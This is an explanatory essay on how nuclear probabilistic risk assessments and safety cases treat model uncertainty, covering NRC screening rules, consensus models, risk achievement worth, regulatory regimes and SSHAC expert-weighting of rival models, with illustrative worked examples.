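# Which model uncertainties may be credited in a safety case for a complex system

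## What are a safety case and a risk assessment, and what does it mean to credit an uncertainty?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them, and developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to. Engineers are supposed to start writing the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system.

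Before safety cases, investigators studied accidents and wrote rules to prevent a repeat, and assurance meant showing that everyone had followed the rules. This works well for building codes, as Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, but it does nothing to prevent new kinds of failure, which matter more as systems differ more from their predecessors. Later standards set objectives instead of methods. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software safe enough, which a safety case must provide.

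A safety case consists of a main claim, such as that a component will not endanger the aircraft; evidence, such as test results, analyses and service records; and an argument connecting them. Each step of the argument justifies a claim from evidence or from smaller claims. For example, an engineer might argue that the component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. Even if good tests support each smaller claim, the step fails if the aircraft has a fourth mode that nobody considered. Rushby calls most such steps inductive, meaning that they strongly support the conclusion without proving it. Proof would require someone to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could fail. Nobody has the resources for that, so some doubt remains in every safety case. Practitioners use the term "defeater" for a stated reason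 to doubt a claim or a step.

### The risk model

Much of the numerical evidence about a reactor comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences, estimates their frequencies and consequences, and adds them up. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduces PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? It attributes the general framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer and the framework's first comprehensive use to the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

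Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid. The fuel still gives off heat after shutdown and the cooling pumps need power, so two diesel generators start up. If both fail, the operators have a limited time to restore the grid connection before the core overheats. An event tree for this case begins with the initiating event, the loss of the grid, and branches at each later success or failure. Suppose the grid fails 0.05 times a year, an illustrative figure from Siu and colleagues, both diesels fail in 1.4 of every 1,000 demands, and after such a failure the grid comes back too late one time in five.

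| Does a diesel run? | Is the grid back in time? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Core safe | 0.04993 |
| No | Yes | Core safe | 0.000056 |
| No | No | Core damage | 0.000014 |

The figure for the diesels comes from a fault tree, which works downward from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Diesel power can be lost in two ways. Each generator may fail for its own reasons; if each does so in 2% of demands, both do so in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Or one shared cause, such as bad fuel oil, may disable both, say in 0.001 of demands. The sum is 0.0014, most of it from the shared cause. Engineers use the term minimal cut set for a combination of failures that is enough to cause the bad outcome, with none that could be left out. The NRC's glossary of risk terms (2013) gives a similar example. Once the grid and all the diesels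 have failed, the electric cooling pumps have no power, so the minimal cut set does not include a separate failure of the pumps.

A real PRA contains thousands of sequences. Adding up the frequencies of those that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, the average number of times per year that a reactor would suffer serious damage to its core. Serious damage means that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped from the plant, whether or not the fuel melts. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors, which ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or from one event in 250,000 years of operation to one in 10,000. A regulator can use these frequencies to compare a plant with a numerical guideline, and one sequence with another, but not to predict when damage will happen.

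### Chance and ignorance

The tree already accounts for one kind of uncertainty. Nobody can know whether the diesels will start on the next demand, so the model gives that event a probability. Engineers call this randomness in events aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. The analyst may be wrong about the probability itself or about the structure of the tree. Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump. The number of times it fails in a series of trials is random, but it has an underlying failure rate that the analyst knows only imperfectly and can learn more about from further data.

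They also admit that where to draw the line between the two is a modelling decision, and other fields draw it elsewhere. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) cites ecologists who class even inherent randomness as lack of knowledge because, they argue, a process only looks random to someone who does not fully understand it. Nuclear analysts have kept the distinction, and since work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s they have divided lack of knowledge into three kinds. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the NRC guidance known as NUREG-1855, is based on that division.

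Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in a model whose form everyone accepts. The standard example for reactors is the failure rate of a component. This rate is uncertain because failures are rare, which leaves little data, and because a maintenance record does not always show whether a fault would have stopped the component from working in an accident.

Model uncertainty is doubt about which of several defensible models or assumptions represents the system. Drouin and colleagues give the example of the seals on the pumps that circulate water through a pressurised-water reactor. The seals may leak when they lose their cooling, and engineers have to infer how they would behave from data gathered under other conditions. Such doubt can change a probability in the tree or the structure of the tree, for instance when nobody is sure whether a given accident calls for one working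 pump or two.

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Some of these gaps are known. For example, a plant's operators may know that it has no earthquake analysis. Most PRAs also omit the effects of ageing and organisational factors, because specialists have not agreed how to model them. Other gaps are failure modes that nobody has thought of. In the example above, the tree omits a flood that swamps both diesels. The calculated frequency is the same whether the analyst left the flood out on purpose or never imagined it. Siu and colleagues warn against reading such a gap as a judgement that the event is impossible.

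The three kinds of uncertainty overlap. Drouin and colleagues concede that changing a parameter can amount to subtly changing the form of the model, but they keep the kinds separate because analysts treat them differently. Methods for handling parameter uncertainty are mature. For a modelling question, analysts usually pick one approach and build the PRA with it, so the final number does not reflect the alternatives.

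Parameters give the simplest example of how uncertainty can change the number. In many American decisions, the regulator compares the mean of the analyst's probability distribution for core damage frequency with the guideline. Siu and colleagues give the example of a lognormal distribution in which the analyst is 90% sure that the frequency lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per year. The median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, but the long upper tail raises the mean to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the analyst had been certain of the median value, the regulator would have used a figure less than half as large.

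Uncertainty can also raise the mean probability that two components both fail if their estimates come from the same data. Both diesels take their 2% failure probability from the same records, so if 2% is too low for one, it is too low for the other. If *p* is the unknown true probability, the chance that both fail independently is the mean of *p*², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. If the standard deviation is also 0.02, that comes to 0.0004 + 0.0004, twice what the simple multiplication gave. Drouin and colleagues call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation and explain in their guidance when an analyst has to account for it.

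### Two meanings of "credit"

Engineers most often speak of crediting a safeguard, which means counting a barrier or an action as reducing the estimated risk. When Drouin and colleagues mention a PRA in which the main feedwater system "is not credited", they mean that the analyst counted no benefit from that system, although it exists and might well help. The small tree credits the operators with a chance of restoring grid power, which lowers the estimated core damage frequency from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

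Crediting an uncertainty means letting it change the risk estimate, the required margin, the strength of the claim or the decision. Suppose a second group of specialists estimates that shared causes disable both diesels in 5 of every 1,000 demands, rather than 1. If the analyst adopts their figure, core damage frequency rises to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, which cancels most of the benefit from the grid's return.

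Crediting a safeguard usually lowers the estimated risk, while crediting a doubt usually raises it, so requiring evidence affects the two differently. An applicant who wants credit for a safeguard has to show that it works. If the evidence is poor, the calculation omits the safeguard and the estimate errs on the high side, which is cautious. If the same rule excludes a doubt because nobody can substantiate it, the estimate errs on the low side, which can be reckless.

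This does not mean that every doubt should count. Some doubts suggest that the risk is lower than estimated, since the analyst may have started from a pessimistic assumption. Pessimism can also mislead, because a heavily padded estimate for one accident sequence can hide another that deserves more attention. Siu and colleagues hold that a PRA should be as realistic as practicable, describe its uncertainties, and leave caution to the decision that follows. They quote the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which warned in 1991 that if analysts build conservative assumptions into the model and regulators then add their own, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered".

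### How a doubt reaches the decision

A doubt that does count can enter in several ways, and not all of them touch the risk estimate.

- A probability distribution: the analyst replaces a single number with a range of weighted values and carries the range through to the result.
- A sensitivity test: the analyst reruns the model under a different assumption and checks whether the verdict changes.
- A bounding analysis: the analyst assumes the worst credible case, such as an operator error that is certain to happen, and checks whether the result is still tolerable.
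- A weight on a rival model: the analyst keeps several models and gives each a probability that reflects its credibility, which Drouin and colleagues describe as untypical outside a few large studies and earthquake hazard work.
- A margin or a claim limit: the designer provides more strength than the calculation requires, or the assessor caps the reliability that anyone may claim, whatever the calculation gives.
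- A condition: the regulator permits operation but requires monitoring, so that a mistaken assumption has a chance of showing itself early.

Drouin and colleagues match some of these routes to kinds of uncertainty. They use distributions for parameters, sensitivity tests for models, and bounding analyses for gaps the analyst knows about. They see no analytical treatment for failure modes that nobody has identified, and for these they rely on safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth, the practice of arranging several barriers so that no single failure or mistaken assumption leads to the harm.

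That matching assumes someone has already accepted the doubt as worth treating. Doubts about a risk model vary greatly in quality. One engineer may have an alternative seal model supported by test data. Another may have a hunch about the fuel supply, and a third may correctly point out that no list of failures is ever complete. The NRC has tests for when a source of model uncertainty matters to a decision, but a hunch or a general truth about lists is harder to classify. Which doubts qualify for which route, and what support does a doubt need to qualify for any?

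## Which model uncertainties must a nuclear risk assessment take into account?

The NRC screens model uncertainties in several steps, which Drouin and colleagues describe as Stage E of a seven-stage procedure, after the stages for missing parts of the PRA and for uncertain parameters. Suppose a plant's owner wants permission to leave a diesel generator out of service for longer during maintenance. The owner adjusts the plant's current PRA to represent the change, then looks for every point where the analysts chose one model or assumption over another. The owner can screen out most of these choices because they have no bearing on diesels, rest on a consensus model, or could not push the result past the limit even if they were wrong. The remaining choices, which could push the result past the limit, are "key" sources of uncertainty that the owner must address in the application.

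These rules still appear to be current. The NRC last updated its index page for *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) on 11 August 2026, and the page lists Revision 1, from March 2017, as the newest version. The filters also depend on a PRA standard from two American engineering societies, ASME and ANS, and on the regulatory guides that set numerical limits, each of which is revised on its own schedule. Drouin and colleagues used the 2009 edition of the standard and expected every later edition to keep the requirement to identify and characterise uncertainties.

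### What qualifies as a source of model uncertainty

By their definition, a source of model uncertainty exists when there is no consensus on the data, approach or model to use, the analyst has therefore made a credible assumption, and some alternative is known to change the PRA and its results. The alternative might change a probability, alter what counts as success for a safety system, or add an initiating event.

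Station batteries are one example. When a reactor loses all alternating current, batteries supply the critical equipment, and they last longer if operators switch off nonessential equipment. An analyst who has no data on how quickly operators do this must assume a time. Another defensible assumption would change the estimated battery life, and therefore the estimated chance that power returns before the batteries run out.

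To be "credible" here, an assumption must come from experts with explicit knowledge and experience of the issue and must have a sound technical basis. Elsewhere in the same document, Drouin and colleagues set a stricter standard, asking for a basis that would win broad acceptance in the relevant technical community. For the alternatives that an analyst should test, they ask only for a sound technical basis. A view that a specialist supports with good data but most colleagues reject would meet the looser standard and fail the stricter one.

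Simplifications do not count as model uncertainty. An analyst who left out detail to save effort should restore it if possible.

An engineer's doubt about how pump seals leak meets the definition if the engineer has an alternative model supported by test data and no consensus model exists. A colleague's hunch about the diesels' fuel supply does not, although a few bad fuel samples might change that. Someone who points out that no list of failures is complete is right, but has not proposed an alternative assumption that an analyst could put into the PRA. That doubt belongs to completeness uncertainty, which the NRC handles elsewhere.

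### Finding the sources and narrowing the list

The PRA standard breaks the construction of a PRA into several hundred small requirements. To find model uncertainties systematically, Drouin and colleagues suggest asking, for each requirement, whether the analyst had to choose a model or make an assumption to meet it.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, wrote companion guidance alongside the NRC. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) shortens an earlier list of potential sources of model uncertainty to a set of candidates that analysts can check for any plant. A supplementary table covers issues that rarely matter to a plant's overall risk but have mattered in particular applications. The guidance covers only accidents that start inside the plant while it is running at power, and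 only the reactors operating at the time.

Specialists met for two days in 2012 to discuss fires, earthquakes, shutdown conditions and "Level 2" analysis, which follows an accident from core damage to the release of radioactive material. Their draft report, NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012), records 133 issues: 59 for fires, 22 each for earthquakes and shutdown, and 30 for Level 2. The participants ranked the significance of each issue as high, medium or low, and described the ranking as subjective. Most of the issues for earthquakes and Level 2 were model uncertainties. Those ranked high included how to estimate human error after an earthquake and how violently hydrogen might burn inside the containment.

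These generic lists are a starting point, and Drouin and colleagues expect the analyst to also look for sources of uncertainty specific to the plant. This is hardest for a reactor that has not been built. The analyst cannot walk through it to check that redundant pumps are in separate rooms, or ask its operators what tends to go wrong, and has to assume that the builders will follow the drawings and that the staff will run the plant as its designers intended. Drouin and colleagues want the basis for such assumptions written down, and they warn applicants to expect the regulator to hold them to those assumptions as the design progresses.

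The next step is to drop uncertainties that are irrelevant to the decision. For example, a longer repair time for a diesel affects only the accident sequences that begin with a loss of grid power, so an owner assessing that change can drop a doubt about the frequency of pipe breaks. But under some NRC guidelines the acceptable increase in risk depends on the plant's total core damage frequency, and an owner who needs that total must keep the uncertainties in the whole PRA. So must an owner who wants to rank all the plant's equipment by its importance to safety.

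For each remaining source of uncertainty, the analyst records which part of the PRA it affects, what assumption the model contains, what an alternative assumption would change, and whether the current one is conservative. For example, many PRAs use the battery life from the plant's licence, two to four hours, although the batteries should last several hours longer if operators shed loads. In a ranking exercise, this conservative assumption can make other equipment look less important than it is.

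The proposed change can also introduce new uncertainties. For example, relaxing the special quality requirements on equipment of low safety significance may make it less reliable, and no accepted model predicts by how much. The analyst therefore has to repeat the search for uncertainties in the modified parts of the PRA.

### What a consensus model exempts

Drouin and colleagues define a consensus model as one that has a publicly available basis, has passed peer review, and has been widely adopted by an appropriate group of stakeholders. For a regulatory decision, the NRC must also have used or accepted the approach for that kind of application. Long-standing PRA practices can qualify without a formal ruling. The usual example is the Poisson model, which treats initiating events as occurring at random at a constant average rate.

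An analyst who uses a consensus model does not have to consider alternatives to it. That is the whole of the exemption, and it has several limits:

- The model's parameters remain uncertain. An analyst who uses the Poisson model still has to give a distribution for the rate.
- Acceptance for one application does not carry over to another, because a limitation that is tolerable in one use may not be in the next.
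- If two consensus models cover the same issue, they should give similar results. If they do not, neither deserves the name, and the analyst must treat the choice between them as an ordinary model uncertainty.

There is no agreed list of consensus models and no formal process for establishing one. EPRI compiled a list of candidates in 2006. The NRC had not reviewed the list by the time of Revision 1, although it had approved individual models for particular uses.

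Reactor coolant pump seals, the earlier example of model uncertainty, show how the exemption works in practice. Drouin and colleagues name two vendors' models of seal leakage as examples of consensus models. Once an owner adopts one of these in an application for which the NRC accepts it, the choice of seal model no longer counts as a source of uncertainty for that decision. The engineer with an alternative seal model and supporting test data would then have no grounds for raising it in Stage E. The uncertainty is dropped because the profession and the regulator have settled on a way to calculate leakage, not because anything about the seals has changed.

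### Testing whether a source is key

A source of uncertainty that reaches this step is key if it could change the decision. The emphasis on the decision was deliberate. When NRC staff presented a draft to outside advisers at the *ACRS Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment Meeting* (2007), Gareth Parry, one of the draft's main contributors, argued that uncertainties "are really only important when you actually try to use the results". George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, agreed that anything else was "just an exercise". Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, asked what measure of uncertainty would result, a percentage or a plus-or-minus figure. Parry answered that the staff also cared about what made up the number and where it came from.

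The quickest test applies when a doubt affects a single basic event, meaning one failure or error at the bottom of a fault tree, such as a valve that does not open. The analyst assumes that the event is certain to happen and recalculates the core damage frequency. Dividing the new figure by the old one gives the event's *risk achievement worth*:

risk achievement worth = (core damage frequency if the event is certain) ÷ (base core damage frequency)

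In Drouin and colleagues' example, the base frequency is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year and the limit for the decision is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. The maximum acceptable worth is therefore 5.0 ÷ 3.0, or about 1.7. If an event's worth is lower than that, even the most pessimistic estimate of its probability cannot push the frequency past the limit. The analyst can then set the doubt aside without deciding which view is right or whether the alternatives are credible.

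A higher worth makes the source potentially key, and the analyst must then find the probability at which the limit is reached. The loss-of-grid example illustrates this if the same limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ applies. That example had a core damage frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year and assumed that a shared cause, such as bad fuel, disables both diesels in 1 of every 1,000 demands. If the shared cause were certain, the frequency would be 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01 per year, about 700 times the base figure, so the event fails the quick test by a wide margin. But the limit is reached once the shared cause disables the diesels in 4.6 of every 1,000 demands. Specialists who put the figure at 5 have therefore found a key source of uncertainty, provided their estimate has a sound technical basis and doesn't rest merely on distrust of the fuel.

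The credibility test matters most here. Drouin and colleagues conclude that a source of uncertainty is not key if the probability needed to reach the limit rests on a hypothesis that is not credible. They also suggest that, where a credible alternative is hard to construct, the analyst might show that the probability needed is unreasonably high. That is a better argument because it gives a reason to think the dangerous value is wrong, whereas the lack of a credible alternative may only mean that nobody has studied the question. In the diesel example, the dangerous value is less than five times the one in the model, which would be hard to call unreasonable.

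Analysts often vary a number by a factor of 2, 5 or 10 to see how the result changes. Drouin and colleagues accept this only if the analyst can justify the factor from an understanding of the issue, or if the owner will monitor the plant to confirm that the factor holds. They suggest checking how earlier PRAs handled the same problem, since the literature has usually accepted those variations as credible. For battery life, they propose trying 50% more than a conservative licensing figure, or 50% less than a figure that assumes the operators shed every load successfully.

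### Doubts that share a source or act together

An event that is acceptable on its own can still be a problem in combination with others. Suppose two events in the 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ example each have a worth of 1.5. If either one were certain to occur, the core damage frequency would rise to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is acceptable. If both were certain, the frequency would depend on how the model combines them.

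| Illustrative case | Core damage frequency per year | Within the limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| One event certain | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Both certain, contributions add | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| Both certain, damage requires both | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | No |

The last row assumes that each event has a probability of 2% and that the events matter only in combination, as with two diesels that back each other up. Losing one diesel does limited harm because the other is likely to work, so each has a modest worth. Losing both raises the result to sixteen times the limit.

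For this reason, Drouin and colleagues require analysts to assess together all the events that a single assumption affects. If the assumption concerns the chance that any of a set of relief valves sticks open, for example, the analyst must set the probabilities of all the affected events to 1 at once and recalculate the entire PRA, instead of adding up the individual worths. Drouin and colleagues also warn that many programs can mark an event as logically true instead of giving it a probability of 1, which deletes whole branches of the fault tree along with the combinations of failures they contain.

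Separate sources of model uncertainty can also interact. One model may estimate how soon the grid returns and another how soon mechanics can restart a failed diesel. Since either would restore power, errors in both models are worse together than the sum of their separate effects. Battery life belongs in the same group because many diesels need battery power to start, and it also depends on the operators. Drouin and colleagues require the analyst to test such a group together, and a source in the group is not cleared by passing alone. They leave the analyst to judge which sources form a group.

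That leaves a gap. Their reason for grouping sources is that they affect the same accident sequences or the same safety function, so their joint effect may exceed the sum of their separate effects. Two unrelated doubts whose effects simply add, as in the third row of the table, do not clearly fall under the rule, although together they exceed the limit. A plant with many unrelated doubts, each just under the threshold, could therefore pass every individual test. A careful reviewer might notice, since NRC staff are supposed to consider the combined effects of the uncertainties before they accept the result.

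An analyst who is unsure about the structure of the PRA, such as whether an accident requires one pump or two, may have to rebuild part of the model and rerun it for each credible alternative. The analyst can avoid this work if the uncertainty concerns a late stage of an accident, and accidents reach that stage so rarely that what happens from there cannot affect the conclusion.

Many American applications must also meet two limits at once. The NRC's guideline for changes to a plant's licence plots the total core damage frequency against the increase the change would cause, and divides the chart into regions. The analyst recalculates both figures under each assumption and checks which region they fall in. The pair might fall in the region where the NRC would reject the application, even if each figure would be tolerable alone. An assumption can also matter if it has a smaller effect but moves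 the result into a region where the regulator would ask for extra precautions.

### How the NRC uses the result

An application can still succeed when it has a key source of model uncertainty. The owner can narrow the request, improve the PRA, or add precautions and monitoring. Drouin and colleagues describe a hypothetical request, worked out by EPRI, to let part of a reactor's heat removal system stay out of service for seven days instead of three. The first calculation suggested that the plant could exceed the guidelines. The analysts removed some known pessimism from the fire model and added precautions, which brought the result back within the guidelines. They then tested the key model uncertainties and identified further precautions for the cases that still came too close to exceeding the guidelines.

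A precaution must address the specific uncertainty it is meant to cover. Posting someone to watch for fires helps if the fires grow slowly, but is useless against a high-energy electrical arc, which does its damage before anyone can respond.

How much the owner has to prove depends on how close the result is to the risk guideline. Drouin and colleagues distinguish four regimes. In Regime 1, the mean risk is below the guideline by roughly a factor of ten or more. In Regime 2, it is closer but does not challenge the guideline. In Regime 3, it challenges the guideline, and in Regime 4, it clearly exceeds it. A plant with a mean risk of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and a guideline of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ is too close for Regime 1, which would require about 5 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

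In Regime 1, a qualitative explanation of why the uncertainties do not affect the decision is generally enough. If the result already challenges or exceeds the guideline before the model uncertainties are tested, the staff treat every relevant source of uncertainty as key. If the owner cannot justify the result, the staff may reject the request as a risk-informed application, which means the owner cannot base the case on the risk calculation.

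The same uncertainty can therefore matter at one plant and not at another. An error that added 3 × 10⁻⁵ would push a plant with a base frequency of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ over the limit, but not a plant with a base frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶. This is sensible if the purpose is to protect a decision, but it is somewhat circular. The analyst uses the PRA to find out how far the plant is from the limit, and that distance determines how hard anyone looks for errors in the PRA. A factor of ten is a generous allowance for most modelling mistakes, but it does not protect against one that makes the risk look a hundred times too small, and such a mistake would itself help to put the plant in Regime 1. The staff do ask whether an owner in Regime 1 will monitor the plant to check the assumptions, which offers some chance of catching the error later.

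### Why the regulator compares the mean

The staff assign a plant to a regime based on its mean risk, even when they have the whole distribution. If the mean falls in Regime 2 and the 95th percentile in Regime 3, they treat the application as Regime 2. They look more closely at the spread only when the mean reaches Regime 3.

Part of the reason is consistency. The NRC's safety goals and the guidelines derived from them are meant to be compared with mean values, so comparing a 95th percentile with them would in effect impose a stricter limit. The mean also reflects some of the uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 NRC staff paper which found that the mean in a typical PRA lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles.

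The lognormal example from Siu and colleagues fits this pattern, with a mean of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ at about the 76th percentile. The plant would pass against a limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, although the 95th percentile, 10⁻⁴, is twice the limit and the analyst believes there is about one chance in eight that the true frequency exceeds the limit. Whether that is acceptable is a policy question, which the NRC answered by defining its goals in terms of means.

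More seriously, the mean usually leaves out rival models. If a PRA uses only one seal model, its mean is calculated as if that model were right, so Stage E requires separate tests instead of relying on the distribution.

### Can a consensus hide a shared error?

The consensus exemption is the most questionable of the filters. Publication, peer review and wide adoption show that many competent people have accepted a model, but perhaps all for the same reason. If they learned from the same textbooks and fitted their models to the same failure records, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements. Requiring two consensus models to give similar results does not help if both depend on the same data. Wallis remarked at the NRC hearing, on another point, that many engineers use tools without understanding them. To the extent that this is true of risk models,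 wide adoption is weak evidence that a model is correct.

The Poisson model is accepted but could mislead, because it assumes a constant rate and equipment may fail more often as it wears. Drouin and colleagues list it among the consensus models but note that it may not suit every situation. An analyst is supposed to check that a consensus model fits the application, but is not required to try an alternative.

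The order of the filters makes this worse. An analyst who drops an uncertainty because it is not key has at least calculated that it cannot change the decision. The consensus filter comes before that calculation, so the analyst drops uncertainties there without knowing how much they affect the result. A model could be exempt even though a modest error in it would put the plant over the limit.

A regulator can reply that the review has to stop somewhere, because almost every number in a PRA depends on a modelling choice. If each applicant had to defend the Poisson model afresh, reviewers would have less time for open questions, and two similar plants might get different verdicts because their analysts preferred different mathematics. Consensus is also some evidence that a model is sound. That evidence is stronger for a model that has been checked against decades of operating data, such as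 one for the failure of standby pumps, than for a model of what molten fuel does to a concrete floor, where there has been very little chance to find mistakes.

This reply justifies ending the search for alternatives, but not ignoring how much depends on the accepted model. Where a consensus model feeds only one or two basic events, the analyst could calculate their risk achievement worth with little effort. A low value would show that the exemption is harmless, and reviewers could re-examine any consensus model with a high one. This would work for many narrow models, but not for one as pervasive as the Poisson model, because setting every initiating event to its worst value would be uninformative.

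Under the current rules, the engineer with the alternative seal model has to persuade other specialists, or the NRC, that the consensus no longer holds. If the engineer succeeds, the analyst must test both models, and the seals become a key source of uncertainty if either model puts the plant over the limit. The test is the same whether nine in ten specialists prefer the model that puts it over the limit or only one in ten does.

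## When experts hold rival models, which of them get weight?

Analysts can put all the rival models into one calculation and weight each by their confidence in it, instead of testing one assumption at a time. They usually do this with a logic tree, which has a node for each modelling question and a weighted branch for each answer. Somerville and Thio describe the purpose in earthquake work as giving weight to every viable model instead of relying on a preferred one.

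*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) borrows the method to estimate how often an electricity grid's frequency will stray past a threshold. Its tree is small enough to follow by hand. The first node has branches for two models of how the grid responds to a disturbance, a physics-based one weighted 0.60 and an analytical one weighted 0.40. Later nodes cover the amount of random variation, the pattern in which disturbances arrive and the effectiveness of the controls. Another node applies only to the analytical model and corrects a bias in it.

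A path through the tree takes one branch at each node, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. For example, the path with the physics-based model (0.60), the central value for random variation (0.50), the Poisson model for disturbances (0.70) and the central value for the controls (0.50) has a weight of 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.105. The analyst calculates the risk along every path and takes the weighted average to get the mean risk.

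In an earthquake study, each path produces a hazard curve, which gives the annual frequency of shaking above each level at the site. The number of paths grows quickly. PEGASOS, a study of Swiss nuclear sites, had 10²⁶ combinations of branches.

### Expert judgement in NUREG-1150

Reactor analysts turned to experts on a large scale in the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), a study of five American plants. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a conference paper on the method, explains that many of the phenomena were too rare or too severe to settle by experiment or observation, so the best available information was the judgement of people who had studied them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* reports the results of one panel, which considered six issues inside the reactor vessel, including whether heat would break a main coolant pipe before the vessel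 failed.

The experts supplied probabilities, so their uncertainty could enter the risk calculation directly. Critics of earlier work had complained about how analysts collected such opinions. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles that the study adopted in response, including choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to recognise their own biases, and documenting the findings fully. For some issues, the project's own staff acted as the panel in place of outside experts.

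### The SSHAC rules

Two studies can disagree even when both choose good experts. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different mean results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose 1997 guidelines set out a formal process for using expert judgement. The NRC's current version of the guidelines is *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, by Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018).

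A SSHAC study aims to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers its upper and lower limits. Ake and colleagues stress that no quantitative test can prove that a study has succeeded, and that such a test would make the process unnecessary. Confidence in the result comes from following the process and from the endorsement of an independent peer review panel. Both are good evidence that the evaluators looked for alternatives and considered them fairly, but weaker evidence that the resulting distribution contains the truth.

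The process separates people who argue for models from people who weigh them. A proponent expert explains the technical basis of a particular model and defends it against challenges, but does not help set the weights. The evaluators question the proponents, test the models against observations where possible, then build the logic tree and take responsibility for it. An evaluator may briefly act as a proponent, provided that everyone present knows about the switch. Ake and colleagues have found this useful because some evaluators acting as proponents have revealed weaknesses in their own models or even proposed dropping them.

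The review panel follows the study from the start. It checks that the evaluators considered the full range of data and models and justified what they included, what they excluded and how they set the weights. Its members are not supposed to judge the weights in detail or ask whether they would have built the same tree.

There are four study levels, which differ mainly in the number of people and how much they interact.

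| Level | Who builds the tree | Outside experts and review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Little or no contact with outside experts; at least two reviewers |
| 2 | A small team | Individual contact with outside experts; feedback on a preliminary model |
| 3 | A team of five or more | Three workshops; ideally five reviewers |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each with its own tree | As Level 3, plus a facilitator who combines the trees |

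Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC regards Levels 3 and 4 as equally reassuring, and every American nuclear plant now has a Level 3 study to draw on. At Level 4, the facilitator often weights the experts' trees equally but must justify that choice.

Under the most important rule for rival models, evaluators must remove any model they consider indefensible and may not keep it at a low weight to appear inclusive. They must also document why they left out any model that exists in the technical community. Drouin and colleagues' credibility test also excludes unsupported alternatives, but a SSHAC study puts more of the burden of justification on whoever wants to exclude a model.

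But Ake and colleagues also warn that experts tend to underestimate their own uncertainty. The published models may not cover enough of the possibilities, so evaluators often have to build new ones. To keep evaluators from fixing on a particular answer, the guidelines recommend that early calculations show only the relative effect of each assumption, not the actual hazard.

### How much depends on admission

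Suppose three models of the same plant give different core damage frequencies, and the evaluators weight them as follows. The figures are illustrative.

| Model | Frequency per year | Weight | Contribution to the mean | Contribution if C is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.625 × 10⁻⁵ |
| B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.125 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
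| Mean | | | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ |

About three quarters of the mean comes from C, the model the evaluators favour least. If they rule C indefensible, they rescale the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375 to sum to one, and the mean falls to about a third. The plant fails the limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ from the earlier examples when C is in the tree, but passes if C is removed.

The exact weight matters too. If the evaluators gave C 17% instead of 20% and kept A and B in the same proportion, the mean would be 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ and the plant would pass. Probably no one can tell 17% confidence from 20%.

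Weighting can also be more lenient than testing one assumption at a time. If C gets a weight of 10%, the mean is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, well within the limit. Under the NRC's Stage E, C would still reveal a key source of uncertainty, because C is credible and puts the plant over the limit by itself.

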